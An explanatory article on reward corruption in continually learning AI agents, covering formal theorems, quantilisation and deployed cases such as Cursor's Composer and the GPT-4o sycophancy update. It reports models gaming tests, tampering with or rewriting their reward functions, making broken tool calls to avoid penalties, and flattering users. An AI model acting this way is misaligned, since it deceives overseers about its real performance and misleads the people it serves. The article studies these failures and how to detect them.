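# Reward corruption and over-confident priors in agents that keep learning, and how to detect them

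## Agents that keep learning, and the parts reward and priors play in them

Developers train most AI systems once and leave them unchanged after release until a new version replaces them. A continual learner is an agent whose weights (the numbers that store what a neural network has learned) or stored memory keep changing with experience after release. Such agents have a long history in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward, and some companies that build on large language models now sell early forms of them.

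Two failures are especially worrying in an agent that keeps learning. The reward it learns from can stop measuring what its designers want, and then further learning makes the agent better at the wrong thing. The agent can also hold a false belief so firmly that experience no longer corrects it. These failures are linked because rewards shape the agent's beliefs, and its beliefs help determine which rewards it receives.

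### One turn of the loop

A programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a function that crashes on empty input. The assistant can patch the one faulty line or rewrite the whole function. Its policy, the rule that assigns each option a probability, might give 70% to the patch and 30% to the rewrite. This time it produces the patch. The programmer keeps the edit, so the software around the assistant logs a 1. It would have logged a 0 if the programmer had deleted the edit.

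That 1 is the observed reward, the score the agent receives and learns from. The true reward is the score the designers would give if they judged the situation correctly, and no log contains it. If the patch stopped the crash by hiding a deeper fault, and the programmer was in a hurry, the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is much lower.

Next comes the update. Many agents carry a value estimate, a running guess at how much reward an action will bring. Suppose the estimate for patches stands at 0.60. A common rule moves it part of the way towards the latest reward:

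new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

With a step size of 0.1, the kept patch raises the estimate to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. The policy then chooses patches more often, perhaps 72% of the time, so the next programmer works with a slightly different assistant. Systems built on language models often have no separate table of values and instead adjust the weights directly to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. They still repeat the same cycle of acting, receiving a reward and updating.

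The remaining 28% of rewrites still matter because they are exploration, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. Without exploration, the agent can't discover that its estimates are wrong. If rewrites fell to one request in a thousand, the assistant would gather almost no evidence on whether programmers liked them.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, distinguish fixed from continual learners by their learning rule, which maps everything the agent has experienced so far to a choice of policy. An agent is a non-continual learner if its rule eventually settles on one policy, and a continual learner if it keeps searching. The paper illustrates this with a toy network of 32 units and 64 adjustable numbers. The network stops at one setting for good if the step size shrinks to zero, but never settles if the step size is continually tuned so that it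 never reaches zero.

### Priors, posteriors and Bayes' rule

A belief, for present purposes, is a probability. The prior is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before the next piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In words: multiply the prior by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then divide by how likely the evidence was overall. Let H be "programmers on this team want a test with every fix", and let the assistant's prior for it be 0.20. If H is true, a programmer keeps a fix that comes with a test 90% of the time; if H is false, 40% of the time. A programmer keeps one:

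P(E) = 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50

P(H | E) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next round, and a second kept fix raises it to about 0.56. If the same agent starts with a prior of 0.001, it needs nine kept fixes in a row before H becomes more likely than not. If it starts with a prior of exactly zero, the probability stays at zero whatever the programmers do, because the numerator is always zero. A prior is over-confident if it gives too little probability, or none, to possibilities that may be true.

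A neural network's prior is, loosely, the output distribution with which a phase of training starts, since the network doesn't store P(H) as a separate value. An assistant that begins the week writing patches 99.9% of the time has a strong prior in favour of patches, wherever that prior came from. In one respect it is worse off than the Bayesian reasoner above, who received a steady supply of evidence, because the assistant can get feedback on a rewrite only after producing one.

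### Measuring confidence

An agent is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the assistant says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred fixes and eighty of them work, it is well calibrated at that confidence level.

Expected calibration error summarizes the gap between confidence and accuracy in a single number. To compute it, we group the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. Suppose the assistant gives 60 answers at 0.90 confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 0.60, of which 18 are right. The gaps are 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12, so confidence differs from accuracy by 12 percentage points on average.

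Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If three right answers have confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.83.

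An agent can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. An assistant that reports 0.70 for every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help users decide which fixes to check. An assistant that reports 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but if half its answers are wrong, its calibration is very poor.

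Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p summed over the options, measures how widely an agent spreads its probability. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Four equally likely fixes give 2 bits. If one fix has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. A low value means that the agent strongly favors some options and will explore little, whether or not those options are right.

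### What changes when learning does not stop

A continual learner's actions determine part of its future data, whereas in ordinary training the data set is fixed. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content and so changes what its users prefer. The coding assistant collects reactions only to the edits it makes, so as it drifts towards patches it gets less and less evidence about rewrites. The edits that programmers keep also become part of the code it reads as context the following week.

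Errors therefore carry over. If a logging fault records every deleted edit as kept for one afternoon, developers using one-off training can drop that afternoon's data and run the training again once they find the fault. In a continual learner, the evening's update has already started from weights shaped by the bad data, and the evening's data came from an assistant that behaved accordingly. Developers can return to a frozen checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent that no longer learns, but the firm's code still contains the edits and the programmers have got used to them. In the formal model that Behdin and colleagues adopt, too, the agent can never go back and live through a history again once it has occurred.

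The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Software libraries are updated, and the designers' goals shift, which changes the true reward. New situations also arise that no finite training phase covered. Some of these are what Behdin and colleagues call black swan events, which are rare, very bad outcomes that an agent may treat as impossible although their probability is above zero. An agent that does this has an over-confident prior about the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

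A test made before release describes the agent as it was on that day. After some weeks of updates, the result is evidence about the current agent only so far as it still resembles the one tested. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of LessWrong posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, argues that safety work therefore loses its "last-mover advantage". At present, safety measures come after the training that gives a model its abilities, but with continual learning, further learning always follows them. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raises the same difficulty for alignment techniques, many of which assume a single static base model.

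### Weights or text, bounded or unbounded

How serious this is depends on where the agent stores what it learns. Suppose several programmers delete the comments that the assistant adds to their code. One kind of continual learner changes its weights, so that comments become less likely in everything it writes. Another kind leaves its weights unchanged and adds the line "this team does not want comments" to a notes file, which the system places in the model's context before each task. Anyone at the firm can read and delete that line, whereas the same lesson in the weights is a small, unlabelled shift in a very large set of numbers.

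Agents more often keep learning through text. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

A second distinction is how far updates can move the agent. In the sequence's third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues call updates unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that testers examined before release, and bounded if it stays within some range of that checkpoint. They also separate legible updates from inscrutable ones, treat both distinctions as matters of degree, and consider the risks much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable. If updates are legible text, a filter can work on what the agent retained. With opaque weight changes, developers can't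 read what the agent has come to value, or simply remove its memories when it strays. Subramani and colleagues concede that text has a drawback too, because if everything an agent has learned is in files, those files are easy to copy into other agents.

The two distinctions do not always coincide. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Such edits are hard to read, but each session started from the original weights, so neither gains nor drift could accumulate. A notes file that grows for a year without review might take an agent further from its tested behaviour than these temporary edits.

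### How far continual learning has spread by late 2026

Most deployed language models still don't learn from use. Subramani and colleagues describe continual learning as largely missing from agents built on language models. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni write in *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) that existing models can't learn continually. On 2 December 2026, Tech.eu reported in *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* that the reasoning models businesses use do not learn continuously and need the same guidance repeatedly, though the article profiles a company that sells a remedy.

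The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites older skills. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls it notoriously hard to solve and mentions some evidence that larger language models may suffer from it more.

Yet some models are retrained often on data from live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the code-editor company Cursor can ship a new version of its Composer model, trained on user reactions, as often as every five hours. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory has opened a platform that retrains open models on feedback from customers' own applications, and that its clients include the legal-software company Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia.

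Text memory has developed at least as fast. In May, Anthropic launched "dreaming" as a research preview, a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and curates its memory (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). According to The Decoder, it builds a new memory store from up to 100 sessions and leaves the original intact, which makes the changes easy to undo.

Scheduled updates that move what a model learns in use into its weights are still only a research result. Google Research (2026) published a post on its "sleep framework" on 27 October. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the model holds new information in short-term components while in use, then goes offline, transfers it to long-term weights and trains on examples it generated itself. The article treats the design as one Google has not yet shipped.

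These reports conflict less than they seem to. Subramani and colleagues count any agent with persistent updates after release as a continual learner, and call it "effective" only if it updates constantly, learns efficiently and keeps its old abilities. Cursor's model is a continual learner by this definition, but nobody has shown a general-purpose language model that is an effective one.

### The case for letting agents learn

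Behdin and colleagues argue against keeping every agent fixed to avoid these risks, because in most real settings a fixed agent isn't good enough and gets worse. They start from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than anything an agent can represent, so no policy within its reach is the best one everywhere. The world also changes, so a fixed policy's performance decays until it falls below some threshold, people retrain it, and the decay begins again. If a reward signal keeps arriving between retrainings, an agent that ignores it performs worse than it could. They exempt cases like the checkers program that has provably solved its game and has nothing left to learn.

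Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a similar argument in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from Sequoia Capital. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in the episode. The two have founded a company to build such agents, so they have a stake in whether they are right.

The evidence from deployed systems is encouraging but limited. After online training, Cursor's code-completion tool showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft used a matching system that learned from live outcomes, which let drivers complete millions of additional rides a year and brought in over $30 million in extra annual revenue. Lyft's engineers tested it by switching between policies in live operation before the global rollout. The Lyft result is stronger evidence because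 riders and drivers want shorter pickup times and completed rides for their own sake. Acceptance of suggestions is the kind of signal a coding tool is trained on, so a higher acceptance rate shows that the observed reward rose, but whether the true reward also rose has to be inferred.

Behdin and colleagues also address the objection that fixed policies are safer because testers can examine them exhaustively before release. They reply that a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. This is right, but it shows only that fixed policies carry risks, not that continual updates are safe. Their own advice to practitioners includes constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves.

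They also state openly that the whole argument applies only where a reward signal exists and can be trusted, and they note that a degrading sensor could corrupt everything an agent learns. But they also call click-through rates, revenue and suggestion acceptance rates reliable feedback that companies leave unused, even though the programmer who kept a patch that hid a deeper fault would have counted as an acceptance.

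## What reward corruption is, and why an agent cannot find it from its own rewards

Reward corruption is a systematic gap between observed and true reward. A single kept patch that hides a deeper fault does little harm. But if hurried programmers nearly always keep such patches, the logged rewards for them are consistently too high, and the assistant learns to write more of them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines reward corruption formally and proves that an agent cannot, in general, discover it from its own rewards alone.

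### A decision process with two rewards

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function C, which turns the true reward of a state into the reward that the agent observes there:

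observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

The subscript is there because a sensor may work in one state and fail in another. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent always knows its state and the reward it observed, but not the true rewards or C.

In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. Suppose cleaning the kitchen has a true reward of 0.8 per step and standing in the shower has a true reward of 0. The sensor works in the kitchen, so C returns its input and the robot observes 0.8. In the shower, C returns 1 for every input.

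After 100 steps in the shower, the robot has observed a total reward of 100 and earned a true reward of 0. In the kitchen, both totals would have been 80. A robot that compares observed totals therefore chooses the shower. Its regret, the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for that world, is 80, or 0.8 per step.

### Noise, hacking, tampering and misgeneralisation

Random noise is a milder problem than corruption because many learning methods cope with it by averaging. A noisy kitchen sensor might show 0.6 on half of all visits and 1.0 on the other half, but the average over many visits would still approach 0.8. Averaging doesn't correct the shower sensor, because it shows 1 every time and the average of a thousand visits is also 1.

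A badly specified reward counts as corruption under the formal definition even if nothing in the system is broken. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. The boat circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race. The score worked as programmed, but the designers wanted the boat to win. The circling states therefore have a high observed reward and a very low true reward.

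Reward hacking is a looser term, and writers don't agree on how it relates to corruption. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses it for an agent that gets more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes, and treats reward corruption as another name for the same thing. Keeping the two apart is more useful. Corruption is a property of the reward channel, whether or not the agent exploits it. A robot that never enters the bathroom has a corrupt reward but hacks nothing. Corruption can also lower a reward. If glare makes the sensor show 0 in a sunlit hall, the robot will leave the hall dirty, and few people would call that hacking.

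In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call an observed reward hackable if some change of policy raises it on average while lowering the average true reward. They showed that almost every imperfect reward is hackable if the agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their result that useful unhackable rewards exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), Laidlaw and colleagues use a narrower definition. Hacking occurs if the observed reward correlates with the true one in the situations that some reference policy encounters, but optimising the observed reward produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy had. For example, a robot that used to clean the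 kitchen and now stands in the shower fits this definition.

Reward tampering is when an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, for instance by overwriting the program that computes the score, from tampering with the information that function receives. An older name is wireheading, which recalls experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button until they forgot to eat. The boat exploited the score as written, so it did not tamper with its reward. Observed and true reward differ for the boat, the overwritten program and the rats, so the corrupt reward process covers all three.

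The definition of reward corruption does not cover goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on game levels with a coin at the far end. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the reward was correct. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. A developer who compared every observed reward with the true one would have found no error.

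The line between exploiting a reward and tampering with it is hard to draw for coding agents. Developers often reward such an agent when its code passes unit tests, small programs that run the code on sample inputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that write the expected outputs straight into their code, or that exploit edge cases in the sandbox, the closed environment in which the code runs. An agent that writes in the outputs exploits what the tests fail to check, whereas one that edits the test file tampers with its reward function. It is less clear how to classify an agent that finds a quirk of the sandbox that reports a pass before any test has run. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from badly enclosed environments, but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy".

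The formal definition treats all of these alike, because in each case the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is 1. But they need different repairs. Better tests would catch the copied outputs, while *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that tampering calls for a design in which the agent can't control its reward signal. Learning to game tests may also lead to tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on increasingly gameable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward functions, without having been trained to do so. This happened in under 1% of held-out trials, and the training sequence was artificial and may not arise naturally.

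A demonstration in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software framework for testing reinforcement learners, does not directly fit the formal definition. One tile of a small grid lets the agent alter its own sensors, and from then on every state shows the largest reward the software allows. A tile that showed a modest reward before the change now shows the maximum, yet C permits only one output for a given state and true reward. We can make the definition cover this case by splitting each state in two, one version before the change and one after. A grid of 25 tiles then has 50 states, of which about half are corrupt, and the agent cannot return to the uncorrupted half. The more positive theorems assume that corruption is rare and that the agent can always return to states it has left, and neither assumption holds after the split.

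### The mirror world

An agent's worst-case regret is its highest regret in any possible world. Suppose the designers can't rule out any pattern of true rewards or any pattern of corruption, and the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues proved in their No Free Lunch theorem that every agent's worst-case regret is then at least half the largest regret any agent could suffer. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world.

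1. Take any world. Its mirror has the same states and the same transitions, but a true reward of r becomes 1 − r.
2. Give the mirror a corruption function that undoes the reversal: for any input x it returns what C returns for 1 − x. A state with true reward r in the original then shows C(1 − (1 − r)) = C(r) in the mirror, exactly as before.
3. The agent makes the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
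4. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. If it earns G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror.
5. Let M be the most that any policy can earn in the original and m the least. The policy that earns least in the original earns most in the mirror, namely t − m.
6. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. These add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.
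7. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world. Choosing the world in which this difference is largest completes the proof.

The robot's two rooms show the argument in numbers.

| Room | Observed reward | True reward, original world | True reward, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The shower reading is wrong in the original world but right in the mirror, where the kitchen reading is too high instead. A robot that spends 100 steps in the shower has a regret of 80 in the original world and 0 in the mirror. If it spends them in the kitchen, its regret is 0 in the original world and 80 in the mirror. If it splits its time evenly, it earns 40 out of a possible 80 in the original world and 60 out of a possible 100 in the mirror, so its regret is 40 in both. No robot can get the larger of its two regrets below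 40. More experience doesn't help, because further steps produce the same two readings.

A similar argument applies to language models. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training in which the reward comes from a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so its only possible error is to accept a wrong one. The training record, including all prompts, answers, verdicts, weights and gradients, then has the same distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that reads only this record can distinguish the two cases.

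To illustrate the problem, Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. Their verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The set-up made this result likely, because every prompt contained the hint and the model's earlier training had included examples of copying it. But anyone who watched only the reward would have mistaken the rising acceptance rate for success.

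### Few corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues don't find the No Free Lunch theorem surprising, because if any corruption is possible, nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. Their second negative result is more troubling because it holds in a much easier problem.

Corruption is rare in this setting. The designers guarantee that certain safe states, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, are never corrupt. At most q of the remaining risky states are corrupt, where q can be as low as 2. The environment is also favorable in other ways. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and high rewards are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

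Everitt and colleagues give this problem to two idealised Bayesian agents. One maximises the observed reward it expects. The other, which they call the CR agent, treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. It has no interest in a high reading as such, and if it concludes that the shower is probably corrupt it stays away. Both start with a prior that gives every possible world some probability. There are nevertheless sets of worlds, satisfying all the conditions above, in which the worst-case regret of both agents approaches this average per step:

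1 − 1/(number of risky states)

With 10 risky states that is 0.9, and with 100 it is 0.99, close to the worst regret possible. (The conference version by Everitt and colleagues has the number of all states in this formula, but the proof in their longer report gives the number of risky ones.)

The proof again relies on two worlds with the same observed rewards. Suppose ten risky states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The CR agent visits them all, weighs the readings against its prior and settles on one, say the state that shows 1.0. In another world with the same readings, that state has a true reward of 0.1, and the state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0. Only two states are corrupt, and high true rewards are as common as before, so this world meets every condition. The agent can't distinguish it from one with no corruption, so it goes to the state that shows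 1.0 and stays there. It earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1.0, so its regret is 0.9.

Making the agent distrust perfect scores only changes which state it prefers. It might prefer the state that shows 0.9, but there is a world in which that state is one of the two corrupt ones. The theorem requires that, in at least one world, the CR agent's prior gives a single state a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others after the agent has seen every reading. Nearly all priors meet this condition; the exceptions are some highly uniform priors that leave a tie.

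The theorem concerns the worst world in a set and doesn't give the probability of that world, so a designer can't judge the risk from it alone. If faults fell on states at random, two corrupt states in a hundred would rarely include the agent's favourite. But an agent that seeks high readings will tend to find the states whose readings are too high, and in the shower and lagoon examples the agent came to prefer the corrupt states. The damage would be limited directly if no reading were off by more than some small amount, but Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because all their examples violate it, including the shower, where the reading is off by the full range of the scale.

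### Each state is the only source on its own reward

Both theorems hold because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If a fault raises the reward reading in the shower, the agent cannot discover the error from the kitchen, and it gets the same wrong reading each time it returns to the shower.

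Suppose the agent observes a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in another, and knows that at most one of these observations is corrupt. It can rule out true rewards of 1 and 0, because both observations would then be wrong. The true rewards could still be 0 and 1, with no corruption, or 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, so knowing the limit on corruption eliminates only one of four possibilities. Decoupled feedback, which gives the agent information about one state while it is in another, can eliminate more.

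### Quantilisation

An agent with no other evidence can still avoid seeking the state with the highest observed reward. Quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, has the agent choose at random among states whose observed reward is high enough. In the simplest version, the agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a random state with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ and stays there.

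The guarantee follows from counting. Let N be the number of states, of which at most q are corrupt. Since high rewards are plentiful, at least (1 − δ)N states reach the threshold. In the worst case q of those are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, while the rest have at least δ. The expected true reward per step is then at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N))

A high threshold makes the honest states on the list more valuable but shortens the list, so each corrupt state takes up a larger share of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the average regret to

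1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

For 100 states of which 2 are corrupt, √0.02 is about 0.14, so the threshold is 0.86 and about 14 states reach it. The agent avoids the 2 corrupt ones with probability about 0.86, and then earns at least 0.86 per step. Its expected true reward is therefore at least 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74, and its regret is at most 0.26. With a threshold of 0.5, the bound on regret would be 0.52, because the agent accepts states with rewards as low as 0.5. With 0.95, it would be 0.43, because 2 of only 5 candidates may be corrupt. The agents in the previous theorem could have a regret of 0.99 if all 100 states were risky.

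The agent has to randomise over states. The occasional random actions that many reinforcement learners already take do not give comparable protection. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt one. A random action then usually leads to the corrupt state, whereas a quantiliser that accepts both states chooses each with equal probability.

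They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had an observed and true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They compared quantilisation with Q-learning and a softmax variant of it. Q-learning keeps a value estimate for each action in each state, and in this test it took a random action 10% of the time. The softmax variant chooses actions with higher estimates more often. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each.

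| Agent | Observed reward, 4 goals | True reward, 1 goal | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.657 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

With four goal tiles, Q-learning and quantilisation get almost the same observed reward, but Q-learning's true reward is close to zero. Someone monitoring only observed rewards could not have told which agent was working.

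The quantiliser's results with two and four goals are close to what a fair draw among the tiles that reach its threshold would give. Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile reach any of the three thresholds, so a fair draw should give an average true reward of about 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. With one goal, the measured averages were lower than this for all three thresholds, and the 0.049 at the highest one suggests that the agent settled on the goal in only about one run in twenty. The paper does not explain this shortfall.

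The averages also don't show how much each run depends on a single draw. With two goals, the standard deviation across runs was above 0.4, because an agent that draws the corrupt tile stays on it and gets almost no true reward. A company that runs only one agent could therefore do badly, even if a hundred such agents would do well on average. The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply to this grid, since most of its tiles have a low reward. Everitt and colleagues give a more general version for environments where the agent can't simply stay in a good state, but its guarantee is often weak, and they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

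### When the corruption itself changes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function never changes, and they leave open what happens if it changes over time and the agent's actions can influence it. Their assumption may not hold for a continual learner. For example, the firm that uses the coding assistant might redesign its editor so that deleting an edit takes two clicks instead of one. More programmers would then leave unwanted edits in place, so the same patch in the same situation would have a higher observed reward than it did before the redesign.

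The mirror argument still holds after this change, because it can be applied at each step by reversing the true reward and adjusting that step's corruption function to match. The guarantee for quantilisation no longer holds, because the agent takes a reading from each state, draws one state and stays there, even if that state later becomes corrupt. Drawing again would require new readings from every state, which an assistant that keeps meeting code it has never seen can't get.

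The number of corrupt states may also grow. If it rises from 2 to 25 in the example with 100 states, the best available limit on regret goes from 0.26 to 0.75. An agent that keeps its old threshold of 0.86 has no guarantee, because all 14 states on its list could be corrupt. An agent that runs longer also has more time to find corrupt states, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop.

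The true reward can change too, and the agent can't tell this apart from a new fault in the reward channel from its rewards alone. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) shows this with a game of two buttons, one of which gives a point each round. A scorekeeper reports the results accurately for four rounds, then starts reporting that the other button gives the point. Either the buttons have swapped, or the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports in every later round. An independent check of the true result in any one of those later rounds would settle the question, because in this game a scorekeeper who starts to lie never stops.

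## Corrupted rewards in systems trained on live use

A company that trains a model on how people use it has to decide which user reactions count as reward and which records to keep. Mistakes in these ordinary decisions have already corrupted rewards in deployed systems, often while the usual measurements looked good.

### Cursor's Composer

Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions. It collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current model and turns them into rewards, which depend partly on the edits the model makes. Jackson and colleagues write that the company runs each new checkpoint through its test suites before release.

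Cursor's Composer model acts by making tool calls, such as commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward that a failed attempt could bring.

For example, suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Attempts then average +0.8 on easy tasks and −0.6 on hard ones. Broken calls are discarded, so they don't change the weights, which has the same effect as giving them a reward of 0. Training therefore makes real attempts more likely on easy tasks and less likely on hard ones, where some of the lost probability moves to broken calls because they are never penalised.

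The recorded success rate would also rise as the model got worse. A model that attempts 50 easy and 50 hard tasks might succeed on 45 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, a rate of 55%. If it breaks its calls on every hard task, it succeeds on only 45 tasks, but the log now holds just the 50 easy ones, so the recorded rate rises to 90%. To remedy this, Cursor kept broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the fault.

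Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, since asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. But a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a change the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests of how the next model handles ambiguous prompts and whether it edits code when it should only answer a question.

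Cursor claims that live training improved Composer 1.5. In its A/B test, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and doesn't say whether the test came before or after the two repairs. The timing matters because a model that avoids risky edits could also improve the first figure, if Cursor counts only the edits the model makes.

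### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. GPT-4o received five large updates in about a year, so it learned from live use far less often than Composer does.

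A thumbs-down is often a useful signal because it usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that adding a reward signal based on users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

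A modest change in the weights of two reward signals can reverse which answer scores higher, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and an agreeable one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.77 and the agreeable one 0.63. At 40%, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the agreeable one 0.72. The order flips once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight.

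Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but the test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which the training had aimed to improve. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

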